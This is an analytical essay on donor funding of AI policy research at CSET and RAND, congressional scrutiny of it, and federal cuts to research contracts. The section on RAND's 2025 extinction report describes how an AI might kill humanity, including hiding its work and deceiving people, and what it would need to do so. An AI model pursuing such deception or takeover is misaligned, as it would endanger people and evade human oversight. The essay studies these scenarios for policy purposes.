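Both sides agreed that Congress and the agencies had too few people who understood AI. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the government would ideally employ its own experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists did not overpower it. Other organizations, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for similar fellowships.

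### Staff loans and Senator Cruz's letters

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits. The home institution usually keeps paying the employee, and the government may reimburse it. While Matheny was at the White House, he used the law to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Documents obtained by the Examiner show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits and the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's work, which makes his case quite different from that of a fellow paid by a donor.

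In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Commerce, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation about such loans (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*). In his letter to the National Science Foundation, he noted that agencies had finished all the tasks due within 180 days under President Biden's executive order on AI but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work, and he asked for a list of everyone on loan, what each person did, and copies of the agreements.

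Cruz named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as funders of government staff, and concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from inside the government. This goes well beyond his evidence, which was largely press reports about two individual donors and the groups they fund. He also noted that the National Science Foundation wanted money to help support 1,630 such positions. The foundation has long borrowed university scientists to run its grant programs, so most of those positions probably had nothing to do with AI donors. The Commerce Committee had also hosted a Horizon fellow and then hired that person full-time, though possibly on the Democratic staff.

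Cruz had a stronger case about secrecy. Agencies did not have to report these loans to the government's personnel office, so neither Congress nor the public could easily find out who was on loan, from where, or who was paying. Publishing a list would take little effort and would also help honest officials.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and that he took orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts. His reply is a good answer to the objection that the loans are improper in themselves, but a weaker one to the concern that one donor's grantees are unusually well placed to get them, an advantage they could have under either party.

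### Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic

The charge was more serious because Moskovitz had taken part in a $124 million investment in the AI developer Anthropic in 2021. Buchanan became one of the main architects of Biden's restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. CSET's main funder therefore had a stake in Anthropic while former CSET staff were making policies that Anthropic favored.

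CSET published its best-known paper on AI chips in 2020, before Anthropic existed, which makes a financial motive less likely. Many people with no stake in the company also wanted the controls for national security reasons. The network's influence had limits, since the Trump administration rescinded a Biden rule on chip exports despite Anthropic's appeal.

In 2023 Moskovitz told Politico that he had invested to promote safety and that any returns would go back into his philanthropy. According to the Examiner, in 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit personally from the stake, but the charity will have more money to give if Anthropic does well, so it would still benefit from policies that help the company. The best remedy would be for the charity to sell the shares, or for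 think tanks it funds to disclose the holding whenever they write about Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who handled the original CSET grant, was on Anthropic's board in 2023, though Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. None of this shows that anyone distorted a research finding, and people who have worried about the same problem for years often know one another.

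### Choosing the people

There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy told CSET what to conclude. The Examiner notes that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that this gives wealthy people's preferences more weight in policy debates even when nobody takes instructions.

A donor can change the mix of views among the analysts it funds through its choice of whom to fund. Suppose a fraction *p* of qualified analysts believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and a donor is *k* times as likely to fund one of them as to fund any other qualified analyst. Believers will then make up *pk*/(*pk* + 1 − *p*) of the analysts it funds. If one analyst in five is a believer and the donor is four times as likely to fund them, they will make up half the group. This can happen even if every analyst writes exactly what he or she thinks, so checking for interference with drafts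 or reviewing conflict-of-interest forms would not reveal it.

Levine said that Open Philanthropy also funded many people who did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe, which would make *k* smaller. CSET's output suggests that he was right about at least some of its staff. But Open Philanthropy chose CSET's first director partly because of his attention to risk, so *k* was probably greater than one among CSET's leaders, who decide whom to hire.

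Open Philanthropy chose CSET's leaders and largely let them find their own questions, whereas the Air Force chooses RAND's questions each year and lets RAND decide who will answer them. Open Philanthropy's approach makes it much easier to start work on a danger that no official is responsible for. It also makes bias harder to see, because readers can check a list of topics for omissions, but nobody publishes a list of the people who did not get grants.

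Whether this kind of selection is harmful depends partly on whether it adds researchers or displaces them. If no one else would have paid for work on catastrophic AI risk, the donor filled a gap. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, worried that Congress might take up AI only once, so that access for one group would mean less for another. More donors with different views would help with both problems, but Transformer reports that the next large source of money may be Anthropic's employees, many of whom already expect AI to become extremely powerful.

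## RAND's donor-funded AI center

Gifts provide most of CSET's funding and government contracts provide most of RAND's, but RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) depends heavily on donors. RAND describes much of CAST's research as "independently initiated and supported by donors", so the center can study how people might lose control of AI without a request from the military.

### How gifts and contracts fit together

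CAST is part of RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division. RAND's four FFRDCs are in other divisions and have their own contracts. RAND built CAST from two earlier centers, the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center. CAST studies how to protect AI systems from theft, how governments could use computing power as a policy tool, and how AI might help someone misuse biology. It also studies "mirror life", a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which might endanger all people, animals and plants. RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, run a project called Canary to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

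CAST draws researchers from throughout RAND, so the same analyst might work on both an Air Force task order and a donor-funded study. The money for the two has to stay separate. The Air Force has no say over the donor-funded study, which does not count toward the defense centers' staff-year ceiling.

Knowledge is harder to separate. An analyst who has seen a classified command network can't describe it in a public CAST report, but she may know which public claims about such networks are wrong. This is one of the better reasons to do both kinds of work in one organization. People also move between the two kinds of work. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the AI chapter of the 2024 federal risk assessment, now directs a center on long-range policy in the donor-supported division, according to RAND.

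RAND reported revenue of $469.7 million in fiscal year 2025, net of subcontracts and research it initiated itself. Federal agencies provided about $334 million, or 71 percent. Contributions came to $59.2 million and foundation funding to $32.2 million, together 19 percent of revenue. Contributions alone exceeded the $55.7 million from the Department of the Air Force, RAND's original client. But donors also support RAND's work on subjects such as health and education, so these figures do not show how much CAST has to spend.

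Companies supplied only $2.9 million, but one of the private clients was Microsoft's business in the Netherlands. At least one large AI developer therefore pays RAND, though not necessarily for AI research.

Donors can have an interest in AI companies too. The division's nineteen listed supporters include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. They also include Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, which both give away money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so the list is less diverse than it looks.

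### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND's president

Starting in April 2023, Open Philanthropy made at least five gifts to RAND. It let Jason Matheny, CSET's first director and RAND's president since 2022, decide how to spend the money. The table combines Open Philanthropy's grant records, including *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*, with Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025).

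| Date | Amount | How Matheny allocated it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program; research fund |
| Later in 2023 | $10.5 million | The same, plus RAND's graduate school and a China research center |
| 2024, probably July | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6.0 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund; graduate school; China research center |
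| Total | $27.0 million | |

RAND as a whole could lose this donor without much difficulty. The $27 million, given over roughly two years, equals less than 6 percent of RAND's revenue in fiscal year 2025 alone. Even if the last two gifts both arrived that year, they made up less than 2 percent of its revenue and about 14 percent of its contributions.

CAST is more exposed to donor influence than RAND as a whole. At the $350,000 to $410,000 per staff-year that GAO's figures imply for FFRDC research, the $27 million in gifts would pay for 66 to 77 staff-years, far more than the hypothetical 25-staff-year AI program at Project AIR FORCE. This comparison somewhat overstates the research the gifts funded, because part of the money went to training and to the graduate school. Even so, a sum too small to matter much to RAND can be large for research on a neglected subject.

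CAST has other supporters. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* lists $1 million from Tallinn in 2025 for CAST's predecessor. The Audacious Project, which collects money from many donors for large charitable projects, also supports the division.

Discretionary gifts let RAND choose research topics itself. An Air Force study needs approval from a steering group of officers and officials, while Matheny could start a research fund himself. He used some of the money for purposes well outside AI safety, narrowly defined. Open Philanthropy categorized its second gift under potential risks from advanced AI, although part of it went to a center for China studies.

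But this discretion belonged to RAND's president, Matheny, and an analyst who wanted to spend the money on a question he thought unimportant would still have had to persuade him or find another source. As with CSET, Open Philanthropy seems to have chosen the person rather than the topics, and it kept the power to stop giving.

### What each kind of money pays for

RAND normally prints a short funding statement in its publications, including the 2024 federal assessment. Comparing each publication's funder with its topic gives some idea of whether gifts let RAND study questions that agencies do not pursue.

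*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, is probably the division's best-known report on AI. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Nevo, who now directs CAST, and his co-authors identified 38 ways to steal weights and described five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that might stop the most capable governments. They concluded that developers could not reach the highest level without years of work and help from national security agencies.

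The division also holds exercises. RAND's *Infinite Potential* summarizes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack and control robots, drones, and water and power systems. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers, who had to work out what was happening and recommend a response. FEMA could have run a similar exercise after the 2024 assessment.

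*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes several possible futures for the balance of power between countries. A separate RAND paper on combining robots with the most advanced AI warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, though it predicts that the benefits of robots will outweigh their risks in most settings.

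The table is a sample chosen to include both kinds of funding. "Probably gifts" is an inference from which division did the work, and RAND may have added money from its own operations.

| RAND publication | Who paid | Question | Is catastrophe treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) | Department of Homeland Security | What could seriously harm civilization? | Yes, with two paragraphs on an AI takeover |
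| *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (2024) | Air Force | What can AI not do in war? | No |
| Report on AI and bias in Army intelligence (2024) | Army | Could AI correct analysts' mistakes? | No |
| *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) | Probably gifts | Do language models help people plan an attack? | Yes |
| *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) | Probably gifts | How can developers prevent theft? | Indirectly, through misuse of stolen models |
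| *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) | Probably gifts | Could AI kill everyone? | Yes, throughout |
| *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* | Probably gifts | Which countries would gain or lose power? | Partly; mainly about geopolitics |
| *Infinite Potential* | Probably gifts | How should Washington respond to rogue AI? | Yes |
| Paper on robots and advanced AI | Probably gifts | What happens when AI can control robots? | Yes |
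| Paper on superintelligence (September 2026) | Probably gifts | What should American strategy be? | Its subject is AI that could cause one |

The two military reports are about whether AI would help the service do its job. Both are critical to some degree, and the Air Force asked RAND what AI could not do. The publications that donors probably paid for are mostly about what AI might do to people outside the military.

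Because the sample is small and hand-picked, it can't show what share of RAND's AI work concerns catastrophe. Military sponsors may also have paid for studies that the public can't see. The Homeland Security assessment, which Congress ordered, is an exception to the pattern.

The biological study is useful for judging donors' influence because its finding was reassuring. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest had small teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. RAND published the result, although people worried about AI risk had often used biological weapons as their leading example. The study had few teams, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and its finding applied only to the models of 2023, not to those released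 since.

RAND's researchers have also paid more attention to resilience since the federal assessment. In July 2026, Jackson argued in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be at the center of national AI strategy.

### The 2025 report on extinction

The federal assessment's AI chapter raised but did not answer the question of what an AI would need to do to cause a global catastrophe. Emily Lathrop, an engineer and one of the chapter's two authors, returned to the subject in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, written with Michael Vermeer, a scientist, and Alvin Moon, a mathematician.

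Vermeer described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. He wrote that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more tangible concerns than "AI doom". He and his colleagues started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove it.

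They asked only whether an AI could kill every human being using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They did not count the collapse of civilization, or consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone or how likely it was to try.

RAND researchers concluded that an AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too spread out for an AI to target them all directly. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that probably killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Some people would survive the nuclear winter. The federal assessment had reached a similar conclusion about existing arsenals.

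Engineered diseases seemed a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Leaving only 5,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion would require a death rate of about 99.99994 percent. Vermeer and his colleagues thought several diseases together might come close to killing everyone exposed to them. But communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find them and kill them by other means.

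Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction even if AI sped it up, since people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could make the whole earth uninhabitable. The AI would have to organize this production without international monitors stopping it.

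In every scenario the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missiles or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep working after society collapsed and nobody was left to maintain it.

Vermeer and his colleagues thought that an AI missing any one of these four capabilities would fail. They also thought that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that all would be extremely difficult to carry out. But they could not rule out extinction, and thought that someone might create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. They therefore recommended reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching for new diseases and funding research on AI safety. They opposed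 shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) called the three cases simulations and wargames, which makes the report sound more like an experiment than it was. The researchers worked out what the physics, biology and logistics would require, without testing what an AI would do.

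A list of four requirements can be more reassuring than it should be. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being met, and the four were independent, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. But an AI good enough at planning to take over chemical plants would probably also be good at deceiving people and at running machines without them. If those three abilities always came together, the chance would be one in 100. The RAND researchers sensibly gave no such probabilities, but readers may still multiply the chances as if the requirements were independent.

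The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objected to the report's starting point. The Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, thinks the decisive event is humans losing control. An AI that governed the world could order some people to kill others, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext. It would not need to hurry, because people would probably never regain control. On this view, isolated survivors offer little protection against extinction, because the AI could search for them for centuries.

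This is a good objection to reading the report as an estimate of the total danger. It is less damaging to the report's question, which was how an AI could physically kill everyone, and the Observatory's scenarios assume that the AI has already won. Still, the choice of means limits the answer, because three researchers can check three known threats but not one that a much more capable system might invent. Their starting hypothesis was also hard to disprove, since that required a conclusive scenario, and failing to find one does not make the risk small.

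Even so, RAND published the report, which filled the gap left by the federal chapter. It is harder to judge how unwelcome the report was to donors. Open Philanthropy already expected AI to be good for society on the whole, so it may not have minded the argument against shutting AI down. Tallinn had more reason to dislike it, since he had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful systems.

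### RAND and Biden's executive order

RAND's gift money first became a public controversy in December 2023, over an executive order that President Biden had signed on October 30. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) summarizes the order's provisions on safety, privacy, discrimination, jobs and the government's use of AI. Section 4 required companies developing certain powerful models to report on their training and safety tests.

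Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that RAND had helped write the order. According to a more detailed account of his reporting in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), RAND staff, including its senior information scientist, had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order, according to the letter. A RAND spokesperson described the help more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

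The senior information scientist was Jeff Alstott, who, like Matheny, had come to RAND from the White House. He also directed the technology policy center that later became part of CAST. In September 2023 he gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations on AI, and the letter says all six appeared in the order. This overlap is consistent with a large role for RAND, but one would also expect it if RAND and the White House were listening to the same experts.

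In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Bordelon, who had obtained a recording of a staff meeting where some RAND employees worried that, since taking Open Philanthropy's money, RAND had become a way to put the ideas of effective altruism into policy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money available, and many of its supporters give great weight to existential risk from AI. RAND maintained that Open Philanthropy's funding did not influence the substance of its policy recommendations.

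RAND's reply is plausible but incomplete. Matheny had been writing about extinction long before Open Philanthropy gave RAND any money, so the gifts probably didn't change his mind. But they did give him a training program and a research fund. An employee who objected to the direction of RAND's AI work could accept that nobody had dictated a recommendation and still think the money had made one group inside RAND much stronger.

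In the interview, Bordelon said he thought Open Philanthropy usually imposed few conditions beyond naming the area it wanted grantees to study. But he said its money was hard to refuse, and that policy researchers who considered the evidence for existential risk too thin were reluctant to say so on the record. He feared that think tanks would all end up agreeing. He also said that researchers who expected AI to be a fairly ordinary technology, with setbacks and gradual progress, were getting little money or attention.

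RAND's publications do not resemble those of an echo chamber very closely. Its biological study found no measurable help from language models, and its federally funded assessment found no compelling evidence for an AI takeover within 30 years. The extinction report later began from the skeptics' hypothesis. But publications can't show how many people kept quiet. Bordelon's evidence on that was a recording of people who had complained and conversations with others who wouldn't give their names, so it is hard to say how common the problem was.

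He also discussed the explanation that AI companies encourage talk of extinction to distract politicians from privacy, bias and copyright. He thought this might not be the whole story, since even critics believed most of the people involved were sincere. It also doesn't explain Section 4 well, because the companies with the most advanced models would have to report to the government.

Helping to draft the order was not obviously improper. Presidents' staffs often ask outside experts for text, and the limits on lobbying by charities apply to legislation, not executive orders. The more useful questions were who had paid for the drafting and whether readers knew about it. RAND's 2024 assessment for the Department of Homeland Security described the order favorably, so RAND was praising a policy its own staff had helped write. The assessment did not disclose this, though it could have done so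 in one sentence.

### What the House letter said

On December 14, 2023, the day before Politico published its story, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The executive order had led NIST to set up an AI Safety Institute, which might pay outside groups for research. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, names three Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Foushee, and three Republicans, Frank Lucas, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte.

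The letter's signers wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential and lack the quality that comes from revision" after criticism by experts. They also complained of disagreement about basic definitions. They wanted NIST to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other recipients of federal research money, not to give up on the subject, and wrote that "scientific merit and transparency must remain a paramount consideration."

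Journalists interpreted the letter differently. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) presented it as a request for details about grants and oversight, while DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) treated it as a warning about RAND. In the passages on research quality, the lawmakers criticize AI safety research in general and do not accuse RAND of letting donors decide its findings. Politico's story appeared the day after the letter, which made it easier to read the letter as a warning about RAND.

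The criticism was fair for much of the field, which published a lot of its work on blogs and preprint servers, but it applied less directly to RAND. RAND has its work reviewed, though it chooses the reviewers, and it publishes its methods in full. The clearest example of the problem at RAND is probably the thin sourcing on AI takeover in the government-funded assessment. Better peer review would have helped there regardless of who funded it.

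FFRDCs would also find the letter's standard hard to meet in studies they can't publish. If NIST had applied the standard strictly, a public report funded by gifts might have met it more easily than a secret report for the Pentagon.

### Criticism after the executive order

In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz sent Matheny the letter that describes Politico's reporting. He gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in the executive order and name everyone who had worked on it. He also asked for a list of every federal grant and contract RAND had received since January 2021 for work on AI or misinformation. He had written to agencies about borrowed staff that July, but this letter went to an organization that gets most of its revenue from the government.

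He was right that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 and that Matheny was on the board of the Horizon Institute, which placed fellows at RAND. But he wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. He also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but Matheny had resigned from it in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

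Much of the letter was about speech rather than catastrophic risk. Cruz linked the order to contracts from 2021 and 2022 under which the Department of Homeland Security paid RAND to research misinformation. He also criticized a 2024 RAND paper by Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra on AI-generated false information, which had suggested that Congress consider content moderation requirements. None of this shows that donors controlled RAND's work on AI risk, and the contracts he objected to were with the government. Helmus and Chandra had warned that a new president could overturn Biden's order, which President Trump did in January 2025.

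Cruz's letter exposed a weakness in combining gifts and contracts. Gifts let RAND study questions that its clients haven't asked, but a member of Congress who dislikes the results can threaten its contracts. RAND's contract business is large enough to sustain it if it loses a donor, but it also leaves RAND with more to lose than CSET, whose government income is much smaller.

RAND has since drawn criticism from both directions. In 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory thought RAND had made AI look too safe. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner again raised Matheny's connections to Open Philanthropy's money and asked RAND for his comment. The Examiner's documents concerned his White House service between March 2021 and June 2022, before he joined RAND and before the first of the five gifts. They add to the evidence that one network of people moved easily between CSET, the White House and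 RAND, but they provide little evidence about whether gifts have changed what CAST publishes.

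## When the government ends a contract

An agency that no longer wants a research organization's advice can usually stop buying it without closing the organization. The Pentagon stopped buying advice from JASON, a group of academic scientists, in 2019. In 2025 it canceled a large part of the work at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), and MITRE and RAND laid off hundreds of people.

### JASON's study of artificial general intelligence

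JASON had produced technical studies for the Pentagon and other agencies since 1959. MITRE managed the group under contract, though JASON was not an FFRDC. In 1995, JASON found that the United States could maintain its nuclear weapons under a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019) credits that conclusion with helping to bring about the treaty. The agency that commissioned a study owned it and could try to withhold it. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) gives the example of an unclassified report on crops that the Department of Agriculture refused to release.

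In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked JASON about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The office seemed keen on the idea, and wrote in its instructions that the military needed a science of AGI to build machines that could cope with unfamiliar and hostile surroundings. Three of its four questions were about whether scientists knew enough to start building such machines. In the fourth, the office cited a 2015 open letter on AI, signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among others, and asked whether anyone could verify that AI systems would do what people wanted.

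JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) answered no to most of the questions. The group advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research "modest" and to put significant money into AI that helps people do their jobs. On the fourth question, it said that methods for verifying AI systems were immature. Deep neural networks, the technique behind most of the recent progress, could fail in ways that engineers had little ability to foresee, so military testers would have to look for weaknesses outside the conditions they expected.

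JASON dealt with the fear of human extinction in about a page. It wrote that the claimed existential threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It argued that the fears came from predictions about AGI, a small field that the advances in deep learning might affect "only modestly". It also quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found no imminent threat to humankind.

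This was weak support for such a confident statement. JASON cited no survey of computer scientists, and the median estimate of 5 percent in the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers suggests that many of them took the danger seriously. A threat can also be serious without being imminent. The forecast about deep learning has held up poorly, since the language models that revived interest in AGI are themselves deep neural networks. But JASON had told an office that was enthusiastic about AGI to spend little on it, and the Pentagon released the report to the public.

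### How the Pentagon dropped JASON

JASON worked under a five-year umbrella contract between the Pentagon and MITRE, with a separate task order for each study. Any federal agency could add an order, up to a total of $45 million over the five years, according to International Business Times. The contract was due to expire on March 31, 2019. In November 2018, the Pentagon began arranging a replacement, and it planned to announce the winning bidder in mid-March.

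On March 28 the Pentagon canceled the competition. It told MITRE in a letter that the research office now needed one study rather than several, so a new umbrella contract "does not make economic sense". It offered to buy the one study. A person familiar with the program told Defense One that JASON was set up to do 10 to 15 studies a year and could not run on one.

A Pentagon spokeswoman said the office had "not terminated" its contract with MITRE, which was accurate because the last task order ran until April 30. She added that there would be no contract after that date.

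The savings were small. Even at the full $45 million, spending would have averaged $9 million a year, and other agencies paid some of that. The Pentagon was asking Congress for $104 billion for research and engineering, more than ten thousand times as much. The research office may have wanted only one study, but that doesn't explain why it closed the contract to agencies that would have paid for their own studies. An official who explained the contract to Aftergood did not know the reason. Nothing in the reporting connects the decision with the AI study, which was two years old by then.

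Less than a month after the Pentagon's letter, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, announced that it would keep the group going. It already had JASON studies under way. Leone (2019), in *Gang of Lawmakers Seeks Answers on JASON Transfer to NNSA*, reported that 28 members of Congress asked the Pentagon on May 3 to explain itself. In June the NNSA gave MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract for three studies, on cybersecurity, high-altitude nuclear explosions and the aging of plutonium in weapons, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. The NNSA funded the work because it needed answers about its own weapons, and it had no similar reason to pay for a second look at AGI.

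### Ending a center and ending its orders

An agency must take a series of formal steps to close an FFRDC. If no other agency takes over the center, the last step is a phase-out under the Federal Acquisition Regulation section *Terminating an FFRDC*. An agency can stop funding a center without taking any of these steps.

| What the agency does | Steps it must take | Position of the operator | Example |
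|---|---|---|---|
| Ends its sponsorship of an FFRDC | Review, decision by the agency head, offer to other agencies, phase-out | Has time to find another sponsor | None of the cases here |
| Stops an order before the work is finished | Written notice | Can normally recover the cost of work already done | IDA's work for the Pentagon's testing office, 2025 |
| Lets an order run out and places no more | None | Has to find other work for its staff | JASON, 2019 |

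*Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience* (Manuel, Lunder and Liu, 2015) explains that federal contracts typically let the government stop work early whenever this is "in the Government's interest". The agency doesn't have to show that the contractor did anything wrong.

Not placing an order is even easier, because the large sums announced for umbrella contracts are mostly upper limits on spending. The Pentagon's contract with RAND's National Defense Research Institute was worth up to $417 million, but the department committed no money when it signed, according to GovCon Wire. The contract was due to end on December 31, 2025. SamSearch's *FFRDCs*, a page from a contract-data vendor, reports a new contract worth $452 million. If that is right, the Pentagon has renewed its relationship with RAND but has not promised to buy any particular amount of research.

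This flexibility makes sense because taxpayers should not have to buy studies that nobody needs, and a center with guaranteed orders would have less reason to be useful. But the rules that make an FFRDC hard to close do little to protect its researchers, because a sponsor could leave a center's agreement in force for years while buying almost nothing from it.

### The cuts at MITRE

MITRE announced in April 2025 that it would lay off 442 people in Virginia. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had announced the cancellation of more than $28 million in MITRE contracts, according to *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees* (JoJack, 2025).

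The canceled contracts cannot explain all of the layoffs, since they come to only about $63,000 for each lost job, probably less than an employee costs MITRE in a year. In Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025), MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, said that some layoffs were in work the company expected to lose and others were in consulting that it had "drifted into" over the years. He did not think MITRE should look like a consulting firm or "a kind of job shop". Peters, who had become chief executive the previous September, said he was already moving the company back toward running FFRDCs and difficult engineering, and that the cuts sped this up.

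Peters made much the same case for reform that critics of "mission creep" had made for decades. He had an obvious reason not to criticize a government that could cancel more contracts, but his account fits the long-standing complaints about MITRE's outside work.

Consulting firms lost far more money in the same weeks. Deloitte lost over 100 contracts worth more than $300 million, according to a federal procurement official, but it could move some people to its commercial business. Defense FFRDCs are banned from commercial work, so they have fewer places to move their staff when a sponsor cuts back.

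Later in April, federal funding nearly lapsed for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalog of software flaws that MITRE runs. Members of CVE's board then announced a plan to move it to a nonprofit foundation. Virginia Business reported that they had been working on the plan for a year, so they had evidently worried about relying on the government well before DOGE existed.

### The Pentagon's testing office and IDA

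IDA's loss came from a decision about one of its clients. In the spring of 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut the civilian staff of the office of operational test and evaluation from 118 to 30 and ended all its contractor support. Congress created the office in 1983 because it thought the Pentagon was not telling it clearly how well weapons worked. By law, no weapon can go into full production without the office's approval.

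CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that IDA then received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office. IDA's president, retired general Norton Schwartz, told employees that the loss affected the whole organization and that it could not keep all its staff. IDA's leaders had thought such a cut unlikely, despite months of uncertainty. IDA kept its FFRDCs, and the Pentagon could stop the work without first reviewing its sponsorship of them.

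Hegseth called much of the office's work "redundant" and said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year, roughly four-fifths of the office's budget of about $377 million. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would effectively reverse a policy set by Congress.

A year later, GAO (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's ability to oversee tests. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The Pentagon probably removed some waste, but it also removed useful work. The cut matters especially for research independence because the office's job is to find faults in weapons that other parts of the Pentagon want to buy. Hegseth could stop the analysts' work without objecting to a particular finding, and the decision does not show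 that he wanted to silence one.

### The Office of Net Assessment

On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that commissioned studies of how military competition might develop over the next 20 to 30 years. RAND was one of its contractors. Hegseth's memo reassigned the staff and told officials to terminate the office's contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists* (2025). It also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office around Hegseth's priorities.

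The office cost between $10 million and $20 million a year, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley had accused it of wasting money and asked how many net assessments it had produced since 2007. These comparisons of rival forces gave the office its name. His question was reasonable, because the office kept most of its work secret. In an article published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), the strategist Andrew Krepinevich answered that the office's record was a reason to reverse the decision urgently.

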